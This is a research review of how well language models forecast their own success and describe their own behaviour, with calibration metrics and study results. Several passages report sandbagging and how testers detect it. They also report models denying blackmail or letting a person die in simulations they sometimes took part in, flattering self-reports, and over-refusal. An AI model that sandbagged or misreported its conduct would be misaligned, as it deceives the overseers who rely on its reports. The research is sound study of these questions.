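Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. This model's forecasts averaged 75 per cent, but it fixed only half of the bugs, so it was overconfident by 25 percentage points. With more tasks, a tester can group similar forecasts and check, for example, whether the model completes about 70 per cent of the tasks it gave about a 70 per cent chance. The average gap between forecast and success rate across the groups is the expected calibration error.

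Discrimination is the tendency to give higher forecasts to the tasks that the model goes on to complete. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every fixed bug is paired with every unfixed one, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the fixed bug had the higher forecast. There are four such pairs here. Bug 1 had a higher forecast than bugs 2 and 4, while bug 3 had a higher forecast than bug 4 but not bug 2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

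A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the model had forecast 50 per cent for every bug, its average would have been right, but its forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which bugs to give it. Overconfidence is easier to correct from outside than poor discrimination. A developer who knows that a model is 25 points too optimistic can subtract 25 points from each forecast, but this does not change the order of the forecasts or the AUROC.

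The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between forecast and result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The four forecasts score 0.275, worse than the 0.25 the model would get by always answering 50 per cent. After the 25-point correction, they score about 0.21.

The timing of the question also matters. Once a model has written a bug fix, it can read it through and notice a mistake, as any programmer could, so its confidence may come from checking the code. Before the attempt, it has only the bug description and whatever information its activations contain about its chances of success. A user deciding whether to hand over a task needs a forecast made before the attempt.

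Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied both kinds of judgement in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. To measure confidence after an answer, they showed a model its own answer and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True". For forecasts, they trained an extra output to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output partly predicted which problems in arithmetic, programming and story completion the model would solve, but its probabilities on these new tasks were poorly calibrated. To check whether the output had only learned which questions are hard in general, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

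### One attempt at a coding task

Most later research also asked models to state their confidence after answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked beforehand, in three experiments with OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's Llama models.

The first experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and estimated its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model then wrote the program in a separate conversation. Reasoning models write hidden intermediate text before they answer, so they could have solved the task before giving a forecast. To prevent this, the experimenters set their reasoning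 allowance to zero.

Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve (AUROC above 0.5). Among the GPT and Llama models, the study found no trend toward better forecasts as general capability rose. The Claude family was the only one in which overconfidence fell steadily with capability.

A fall in overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. If a model always forecasts an 80 per cent chance of success, and its successor does the same but solves 50 per cent of the tasks instead of 30, the overestimate shrinks from 50 points to 30 although the forecasts haven't changed. This doesn't explain why the Claude models' AUROC, which measures how well forecasts separate the tasks a model solves from those it fails, also appeared to rise with capability. Most of the Claude models still had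 a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In the second experiment, each model acted as a software contractor. It received nine contract offers in a row, each for one coding task, and could accept or decline each one. The model earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. Earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in its input, so it could learn from them.

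Barkan and colleagues arranged for half of the contracts to be beyond the models. They collected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They then listed all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts, and filled each place with a task of the right kind. (For GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced some of the tasks to keep the same balance.)

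A model that puts its chance of success at 80 per cent expects each contract to earn

0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60

If the model accepts every contract on that basis, it succeeds on half of them and earns nothing on average (0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0). With perfect foresight, it would accept only the solvable half and average 50 cents per contract offered. Over nine contracts, its forecasts imply earnings of $5.40, compared with an average of $0 from accepting every contract and $4.50 with perfect foresight.

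Declining more contracts raises a model's average earnings only if it declines unsolvable contracts more often than solvable ones. A model that accepts half of the contracts at random still averages zero. A model that accepts 70 per cent of the solvable contracts and 30 per cent of the unsolvable ones also accepts half, but it averages 20 cents per contract.

The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT 4.1 hardly changed over the nine contracts despite its losses, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of its contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more selective without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. At the ninth contract, every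 model's average forecast was still above 50 per cent.

The instructions told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more judicious afterwards. The experiment therefore measured how well they followed this advice, and they might not have drawn the same lesson without it. The results are also limited as evidence of self-knowledge, because every task could be solved either by all the models or by none. A model could earn the maximum profit by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything specific to itself.

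Barkan and colleagues also used the contracts to check whether the models' choices were related to their stated percentages. A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept whenever the chance of success is above 50 per cent. The models behaved as if they had a higher threshold. For example, a contractor who accepts only above 75 per cent treats losing a dollar as three times as important as gaining one. Each model kept to its own threshold quite consistently, so its choices were approximately rational given its forecasts. But because the forecasts were too high, those choices earned less than they could have.

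This result suggests that a stated percentage reflects an estimate the model uses to make its decision. But the required format put the percentage before the decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "90%" may write "YES" because it is the natural continuation, even if the number did not come from such an estimate.

### Forecasts during longer work

The third experiment tested whether models judge their chances better after starting a task. Ten models worked as agents on 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. A technical fault excluded the remaining problem. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per problem, such as opening a file or running a test. It estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The experimenters could let some of the reasoning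 models reason, because no model could complete these tasks in a single hidden chain of reasoning.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT 4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues attributed this to how the models' confidence grew. It rose quickly on problems a model would eventually solve, which separated them from the rest, but it kept rising slowly on problems the model would fail, and the gap closed.

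All the OpenAI models except GPT 5.1 with reasoning discriminated better as they worked through a task. For four of the ten models (GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning), the final estimate discriminated significantly better than the one after the first tool call. Several Sonnet models also recovered when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted. The reasoning models did no better overall than the others, contrary to what the experimenters had expected.

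The study had no human comparison, so it does not show whether programmers would have forecast better. Barkan and colleagues cite research by Cash and colleagues in which language models predicted their own success on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures at least as well as people predicted theirs. The newest models in the coding study, GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The results give little basis for guessing how later models would do, because capability and forecasting improved together in only one model family.

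Some researchers worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. Overconfidence can make this harder, because the model has to know which questions it can answer to reach a chosen score. Suppose it can answer 60 out of 100 questions, thinks it can answer 80, including those 60, and wants to score 50. It deliberately fails 30 of the 80 at random, so on average it answers only 37.5 correctly. Barkan and colleagues suggest that testers could probably detect such a shortfall in current models.

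### Tasks that mix two skills

Many practical tasks require several skills at once, and a model that is good at each may be bad at combining them. In *MIRROR*, a benchmark published in April 2026, Wang asked 16 models from eight laboratories to forecast their success on 112 tasks that each combined two of eight subject areas. Every model's average confidence was above 73 per cent and no model's accuracy reached 54 per cent, so all 16 overestimated their success by more than 19 percentage points.

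Wang also tested whether a model would act more carefully if it knew its own record. In subjects where a model had scored poorly, it went ahead without help and answered wrongly on about 60 per cent of task components. Showing the model its scores made no difference. The figure fell to about 51 per cent when the prompt also told the model how to act on its scores, and to about 14 per cent when a separate program used the scores to decide which parts the model could attempt. The last fall was partly automatic, because a model can't fail a task it isn't allowed to attempt. Overall success, including on tasks passed to an imperfect helper, rose from about 37 to 47.5 per cent.

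These results need some caution because several of the paper's figures differ between its text and its tables. The evidence for overconfidence comes from the forecasts on mixed tasks. Wang also cites the positive "MIRROR gap" in every model as evidence, but this gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and when it does not, so it can never be negative and doesn't measure whether the model bets too much.

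### Acting on confidence without stating it

A model that has learned to sound confident might still act on a more accurate estimate of its chance of success. Psychologists who study animals also infer confidence from behavior. A monkey can't report how sure it is, so they let it skip difficult trials and see which ones it skips. Ackerman (2025) adapted this method for 17 language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*.

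In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first sees how an imaginary teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, without having to state a probability. The goal is to maximize the team's total score, so if the model can predict which questions it would get wrong, it should pass those in particular to the teammate. Ackerman compared the model's choices with its results on the same questions in an earlier test, and controlled statistically for visible signs of difficulty such as subject and length.

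Many models delegated questions they had failed more often than questions they had answered correctly, but the effect was small. The correlation between their choices and their earlier results never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. For some models, Ackerman could also measure how evenly they had spread their probabilities over the possible answers. This measure of uncertainty predicted delegation better, with a correlation of up to nearly 0.5. A model may therefore act on its uncertainty and still delegate the wrong questions, because its uncertainty is a poor guide to which answers are correct.

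Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering questions themselves, and Ackerman suspects that later training gave them this tendency. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must give a different one, but it isn't shown the earlier answer. To do this reliably, it must work out what it would have said and avoid it. As a control, Ackerman gave the same question with a message that the earlier response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often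 as they should have. They might also have done this without anticipating their earlier answer, by choosing implausible options or answering more erratically. On both sets of questions he analysed, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an increase that these alternatives could not explain.

The models that did well in one game often did poorly in the other. When Ackerman presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, he described judging one's confidence and anticipating one's answer as separate skills. He also acknowledged that a model might delegate without any introspection, based on what it learned during training about which kinds of question it is bad at.

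### What activations predict before an answer

Researchers can also look for a forecast in a model's activations rather than in its statements or choices. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations labelled with whether the model went on to succeed at the task.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

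*w* = average(correct) − average(incorrect)

The result is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a new question lies along it, the more likely the probe considers a correct answer. They found the direction using trivia questions alone and then tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model for its confidence, and trained a separate classifier that read only the text of the question. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six open models they tested:

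| Questions | Stated confidence | Classifier reading the question | Probe reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Birth years | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

On factual questions, the probe of the models' activations predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Across all six models, the probe scored between 0.73 and 0.83 on trivia, while stated confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The classifier that read only the question did slightly better than the probe on trivia for most models but usually lost this advantage on new subjects, which suggests that the probe was using information about the model as well as the question. For Llama 3.3 70B, however, the probe was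 no better than chance on word problems and less accurate than stated confidence on simple arithmetic.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the researchers gave it examples of the model's right and wrong answers, whereas nobody had trained the model to state its confidence on the same questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that about 160 examples were enough for the probe to get good results. But a model that has never received such feedback may have no way to turn a useful pattern in its activations into a percentage.

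A probe trained on mathematical problems can sometimes predict a model's success at mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics and programming tasks, again using activations from before the first word of the answer. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason briefly, the probe had an AUROC of 0.78 for success on mathematics. When the model reasoned at length, its success rate rose from 86.6 to 92 per cent, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64.

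One explanation is that the outcome increasingly depends on reasoning the model has not yet done. That would fit the earlier argument that a quick forecast can't contain a full simulation of the task. But a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 with long reasoning, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a simple probe could not detect. The flexible probe did not help predict the share of attempts that would succeed, so neither explanation covers all the results.

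These probes partly detect how hard a task is in general. On problems from a school mathematics competition, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard students had found each problem, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The wording of a task can also help predict success. For one small programming model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, but a method that used only the words in the task description reached 0.86. Still, the probes predicted the model's failures better than student difficulty did, so the activations do contain information specific to the model.

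More recent work has found the same gap between activations and statements, although much of it concerns confidence during or after an answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three domains it tested. The probes were generally better calibrated when they used activations from after the solution rather than before it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that a probe predicts whether the final answer is correct more accurately towards the end of the model's reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model trained to forecast events was right only 70 per cent of the time when it stated a confidence of 93 per cent, while a probe's probabilities stayed close to the actual frequencies.

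A developer can use a probe without the model stating its confidence. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probe to send each problem to one of several models, reserving expensive reasoning for problems that seemed to need it. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70 per cent lower cost.

### Training a model to forecast

Developers can also train the model itself to state better probabilities, by rewarding it according to the Brier score. Suppose the model's true chance of success is *p* and it states *q*. Its expected penalty is

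*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. A model with a true chance of 60 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it forecasts 60 per cent and 0.33 if it forecasts 90 per cent. Honest forecasts therefore have the lowest expected penalty, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. It did affect the outcome when the programmer gave a confident assistant fewer details.

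*When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes recent methods that use rewards of this kind, including work by Damani and colleagues and by Bani-Harouni and colleagues in 2025. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead trains a reasoning model's stated confidence using what a probe reads from its activations. Before this training, the confidence stated by a Qwen model from Alibaba had an expected calibration error of 66 percentage points on one set of factual questions.

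Good calibration on the training tasks may not carry over to others. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to forecast their success, but the forecasts were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. After training on trivia, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* could still rank mathematics problems by the chance of success, but its probabilities were also poorly calibrated. A developer who trains a model to forecast its success on trivia would therefore need to test its forecasts on software repairs before relying on them for that work.

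### Missing information or a habit of sounding able

A model might overestimate itself because it lacks the information to forecast its success accurately, or because training has made it tend to sound capable. The experiments provide evidence for both explanations.

The best evidence for a habit comes from the probes, which, on factual questions, find information in the model's activations that its statements leave out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, at least in the models and task it examined, stated confidence is a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible rather than a graded report on the computation. Some models' reluctance to delegate to a perfect teammate also looks like a habit, and it appears in their choices as well as their words.

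But a model can become less optimistic without learning which tasks it will complete. In the contract experiment, Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after failures but no better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Probes are also less accurate when the answer depends on long reasoning, which suggests that a good forecast may sometimes be unavailable before the work begins. Even when a probe can detect a pattern that predicts success, that pattern may not affect what the model writes. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* makes the related point that a direction that predicts correctness may not be the best one for changing the model's reasoning.

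Barkan and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because they recorded only statements and choices. They also used one wording for the forecasting question in each experiment. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks do this, although stated confidence varies with the wording. A more informative experiment would vary the wording and record activations, then train the model on its own successes and failures. If training lowered its forecasts but left the AUROC unchanged on new tasks, the model would have lost a habit of forecasting too high without gaining information about which tasks it can do. To show that any remaining accuracy came from privileged access, the experiment would also need outside forecasts for comparison, such as ones based on other models' scores on the same tasks.

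### Abilities that a model underestimates

A model that is overconfident on average can still underestimate its ability on particular tasks. Ackerman found that several models were more likely to delegate factual questions that called for a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. They may have been applying the generalisation that language models are bad with numbers. Nearly 30 per cent of the signs of difficulty that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the models were more likely to get right.

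The coding forecasts were also about performance under fixed conditions, not capability. In Barkan and colleagues' first two experiments, a model had one attempt, without tools or extended reasoning. A forecast could be too high for those conditions but too low for what the model could do if it ran its program and corrected the errors.

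## Experiments in which models describe how they would behave

To predict whether it will succeed, a model has to anticipate its answer and judge whether that answer will be right. Researchers can remove the second requirement by asking the model only what it would do, then running it to check. A 2024 experiment of this kind found signs of privileged access, but later studies with different controls mostly did not.

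### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet given. Suppose a model completes the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". When asked in a separate conversation what the second character of its answer to that prompt would be, it should reply "u". The researchers asked for a property because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and simply complete the phrase. They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more profitable option. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

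Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always given the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of prompts, and tested it on six other sets. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

This improvement doesn't demonstrate privileged access, because an outsider could also learn patterns from 30,000 examples. The experimenters therefore trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples:

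| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so GPT-4o was not simply the better forecaster. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. Fine-tuning had also slightly changed Llama's behaviour, so the experimenters trained GPT-4o on Llama's answers after the change, which should have given GPT-4o a small advantage. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself less than one percentage point more accurately than other models predicted it.

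Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about its behaviour would change when the behaviour did. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that it answered many prompts differently, but gave it no new examples of predictions. Its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old answers 21.7 per cent of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

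The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the example, earlier layers would work out "Fuji" and later layers would extract the "u", all within one forward pass. The researchers did not look for this process in the activations, but it would explain where the models failed. A single pass can't compute a whole story, and the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the length of an answer, the tone of a film review or the name of a story's main character.

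The advantage also disappeared when models predicted a short and practically important behaviour, whether a model changes its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks on which self-prediction succeeded had no practical use, because anyone could run the model on the prompt and read the answer. The models are now more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

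### Naming a habit learned in training

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can summarize its general behaviour. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe the habit in statements like "The code I write is insecure" (reported in Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*).

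Song, Mahowald and Hu offer an explanation that doesn't require introspection. The models' original training text may already have linked insecure code with admissions of writing it, in which case training a model to produce such code would also make the admission more likely. Researchers could test this by showing a second model the same training examples and asking it to describe a programmer who writes such code. If its description were just as accurate, the first model's statement would not be evidence of privileged access. The statement would still be true, and it could alert a developer who had overlooked the insecure code in the training data.

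### Describing tendencies across situations

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' accounts of themselves were mostly generic. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, making twelve configurations in all. The nine evaluations covered behaviours ranging from bias in loan decisions to blackmail in a simulated company.

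Each evaluation measured how often a model did something under different conditions. In one, a model answered multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and the user then insisted that a different option was right. The researchers recorded how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject, and separately asked it to estimate these rates. The correlation between the estimates and the measured rates shows how well the model knows which subjects it is most likely to give up correct answers in.

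A good correlation could still come from general knowledge of AI assistants. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also tested how well other models' estimates about themselves predicted the model, and how well the other models' measured behaviour did. The table gives the average correlation over all nine evaluations, and the correlation for the one called Capability, which measures accuracy in different academic subjects:

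| Basis of the prediction | All nine | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 | 0.62 |
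| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Seeing the test items helped the models considerably, but they predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Other models' estimates were better still, perhaps partly because averaging several estimates reduces noise. In a comparison without this advantage, a model's estimates correlated almost equally with its own behaviour (0.27) and with that of other models (0.25).

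Seeing a record of their past behaviour did not give the models a special advantage in predicting their own behaviour either. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its measured rates under other conditions, its estimates reached a correlation of 0.19, while estimates by a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. They also had six models read one another's records. Given the relevant record, a model on average predicted its own behaviour no better than it predicted another model's.

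The Capability results bear most directly on whether a model knows what it can do. Other models' scores were a much better guide to a model's strong and weak subjects than its own estimates, even after it had seen the exact questions. However, there was very little about any one model to know, because models largely find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

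1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and that of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 98 per cent of *c*, the share is about 0.04, which is their estimate for Capability. This evaluation could therefore hardly have detected privileged access. It does show that the models were poor at judging which subjects are hard for models generally. Other models' scores, for their part, can't reveal an ability that only the new model has.

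At the other extreme, about 97% of the variation was specific to the model in a test where customers pressed an airline's AI agent to break company policy. Even when models were shown the items, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.11 with their behaviour. But they saw only the start of each conversation, and each correlation was calculated from just seven conditions. The evaluation of demographic bias is more informative, because models saw everything that defined a case and about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model. In that evaluation, models' estimates about themselves and their estimates about AI agents in general both had a correlation of 0.26 with their behaviour.

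In the demographic bias and user-pressure evaluations, a model's estimates of its own behaviour were slightly more accurate than predictions based on other models' behaviour. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the model may have detected a feature of the items that would apply to many models outside the study. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

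### The flattering shift

The models did answer differently when a question was about themselves, but mainly in a way that made them look better. In the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, their estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. In the Capability evaluation, where a high rate reflects well on a model, their estimates were higher for themselves.

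The wording of the question explains part of the shift. "Would you do this?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about agents in general invites an estimate of how often it happens. When the six smaller models were tested with different wordings, 72 per cent of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of those about a typical assistant. One Gemini model estimated that it would exploit a scoring error 75 per cent of the time, but its estimate dropped to zero when the prompt described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points.

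These denials could be badly wrong. In simulated scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting a person die, the models' estimates of how often they would do these things stayed close to zero, even when the prompt contained the full scenario. However, the measured rate of letting the person die reached 85 per cent in some cases. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully determine whether the models didn't know how they would behave or were deliberately misreporting it. They also added the analysis of the flattering shift after seeing the test results.

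Models can underrate their abilities as well as overrate them. Given only a description of the Capability test, they underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points and that of AI agents in general by 15. When they saw the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points.

### Why training on a model's record changes what it describes

A developer could try to improve a model's self-descriptions by fine-tuning it on measurements of its own behaviour. But the same weights produce both the descriptions and the behaviour, so training one can change the other. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60 per cent of some kind of question, and the developer trains it to report this figure. If the training also raises the actual rate to 70 per cent, the report is out of date. The developer can measure again and train the model to report 70, but the rate may move again. The procedure succeeds only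 if it reaches a fixed point, where training the model to report the measured rate leaves that rate unchanged.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models this way. They measured how much more readily each model endorsed a behaviour when doing so required a "yes" than when it required a "no". This gap differs a lot between models, so general knowledge is little help in predicting it. On new categories of question, the correlation between predicted and measured gaps rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The training also changed the gap itself, by only 0.05 in Gemma but by 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B. Blandfort and Pawar concluded that the fine-tuned Llama was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

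The improvement also carried over to a quite different test, in which all four models became better at describing their demographic bias. The researchers could not fully explain this gain by the models' behaviour becoming more typical. But the models' estimates from exact test items did not consistently improve. Training on properties of single answers, as in Binder's experiment, made models better at predicting those properties but not at describing their general tendencies.

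### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Binder's result is complicated by the differences in training data and design between Llama and GPT-4o. Llama may have predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did because of something any similar model would share. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore included very similar models among the 21 open models they tested, such as versions of the same OLMo model that began training from different random weights.

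Researchers compared the probabilities a model gives to sentences with its stated judgements. For example, they measured whether a model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence or to a slightly different ungrammatical one, then asked it which was better English. If the model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its judgements should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

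In experiments by Song and her co-authors, models usually gave correct answers, so they seemed to understand the question, but the correlation between their judgements and their own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. It was no higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a nearly identical model, and only about 0.03 higher than with those of an unrelated model. The researchers got the same result when they asked which word was more likely to come next, even in nonsense sentences with no right answer. Nearly identical models behave so similarly that a little privileged access would be hard to detect, and the researchers acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. They also did not fine-tune the models, whereas Binder's models had needed fine-tuning.

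The dispute over whether models can report their own temperature setting also raised the question of what counts as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, used a "lightweight" definition, in which an accurate report of an internal state counts as introspection if that state helped to cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition would count as introspection a person's report that she has a fever, even if she woke up and learned it from a thermometer reading someone took while she slept. They require the method behind the report to be more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

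Under this definition, what Binder's experiment shows about privileged access depends on whether the outsider may run the model or only study examples of its behaviour. An outsider who can run Llama on the prompt can find the second letter of its answer with little computation, and much more accurately than Llama, which was right 48.5 per cent of the time. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's work as evidence of privileged access in fine-tuned models.

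### Refusals, difficulty and personality

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested self-descriptions on more familiar tasks by asking 15 models to predict which words they would associate with a given word, which requests they would refuse, and which questions they would find hard. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best average score, 73 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the group, averaged 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

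On word associations, the best model, o4-mini, scored only 63 per cent. All the models predicted that they would list too many of the words they were shown. Most of those words had not appeared in their lists, so always answering "no" would have beaten the 50 per cent baseline. On refusals, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse a question which, by their own later judgement, they then answered. Replies in the wrong format also counted as errors, so the scores partly reflect how well models followed instructions.

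Models did somewhat better at ranking four questions by difficulty. Larger models put about 70 per cent of the pairs of questions in the right order, and smaller ones about 60 per cent. Reasoning models answered 88.2 per cent of the questions correctly, against 80.1 per cent for comparable models without reasoning, but ranked their difficulty no better. Ezra and colleagues did not compare these rankings with ones made by other models, so the models may have succeeded by knowing which questions are hard in general.

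In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) examined whether models that describe themselves as more cautious or wordy than others really are. Earlier studies had used human personality questionnaires, which may not suit language models. Contreras instead wrote 300 questions about behaviours typical of models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and asked every model each question 30 times. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

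The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The difficulty of judging the traits doesn't fully explain this, since people's ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with those of language models acting as judges. The human raters were most reliable when judging how guarded a model was, yet their ratings of this trait had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

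Self-descriptions came closest to human ratings on wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models this could still be chance. Models' descriptions of their own wordiness were hardly related to the number of words they wrote. For responsiveness, a broad trait close to helpfulness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judgements of other language models but only 0.18 with those of people. A developer who uses only another model to check a self-description could therefore find it more accurate than people would.

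### How both sets of results can hold

The positive and negative results come from different tasks. Binder's models predicted a feature of a short answer to a prompt they were reading, while Blandfort and Pawar's models had to estimate rates across many situations. A model might work out a short answer in one forward pass even if, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest, no single pass represents such a rate. The studies overlap most closely in testing whether a model can predict if it would give way to a user, and neither found a clear advantage for a model predicting its own behavior there.

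Betley's result is compatible with both. A model could correctly say that it writes insecure code but be unable to tell on which tasks it does so most often. Describing a strong habit in general may be much easier than ranking situations by how often they bring out a weaker one.

Binder's models predicted their own behavior poorly until the experimenters fine-tuned each one on its own answers, which is consistent with the weak results that others found without such training. Ordinary assistants have not had this training, so the weak results are more relevant when a person asks one how it will behave.

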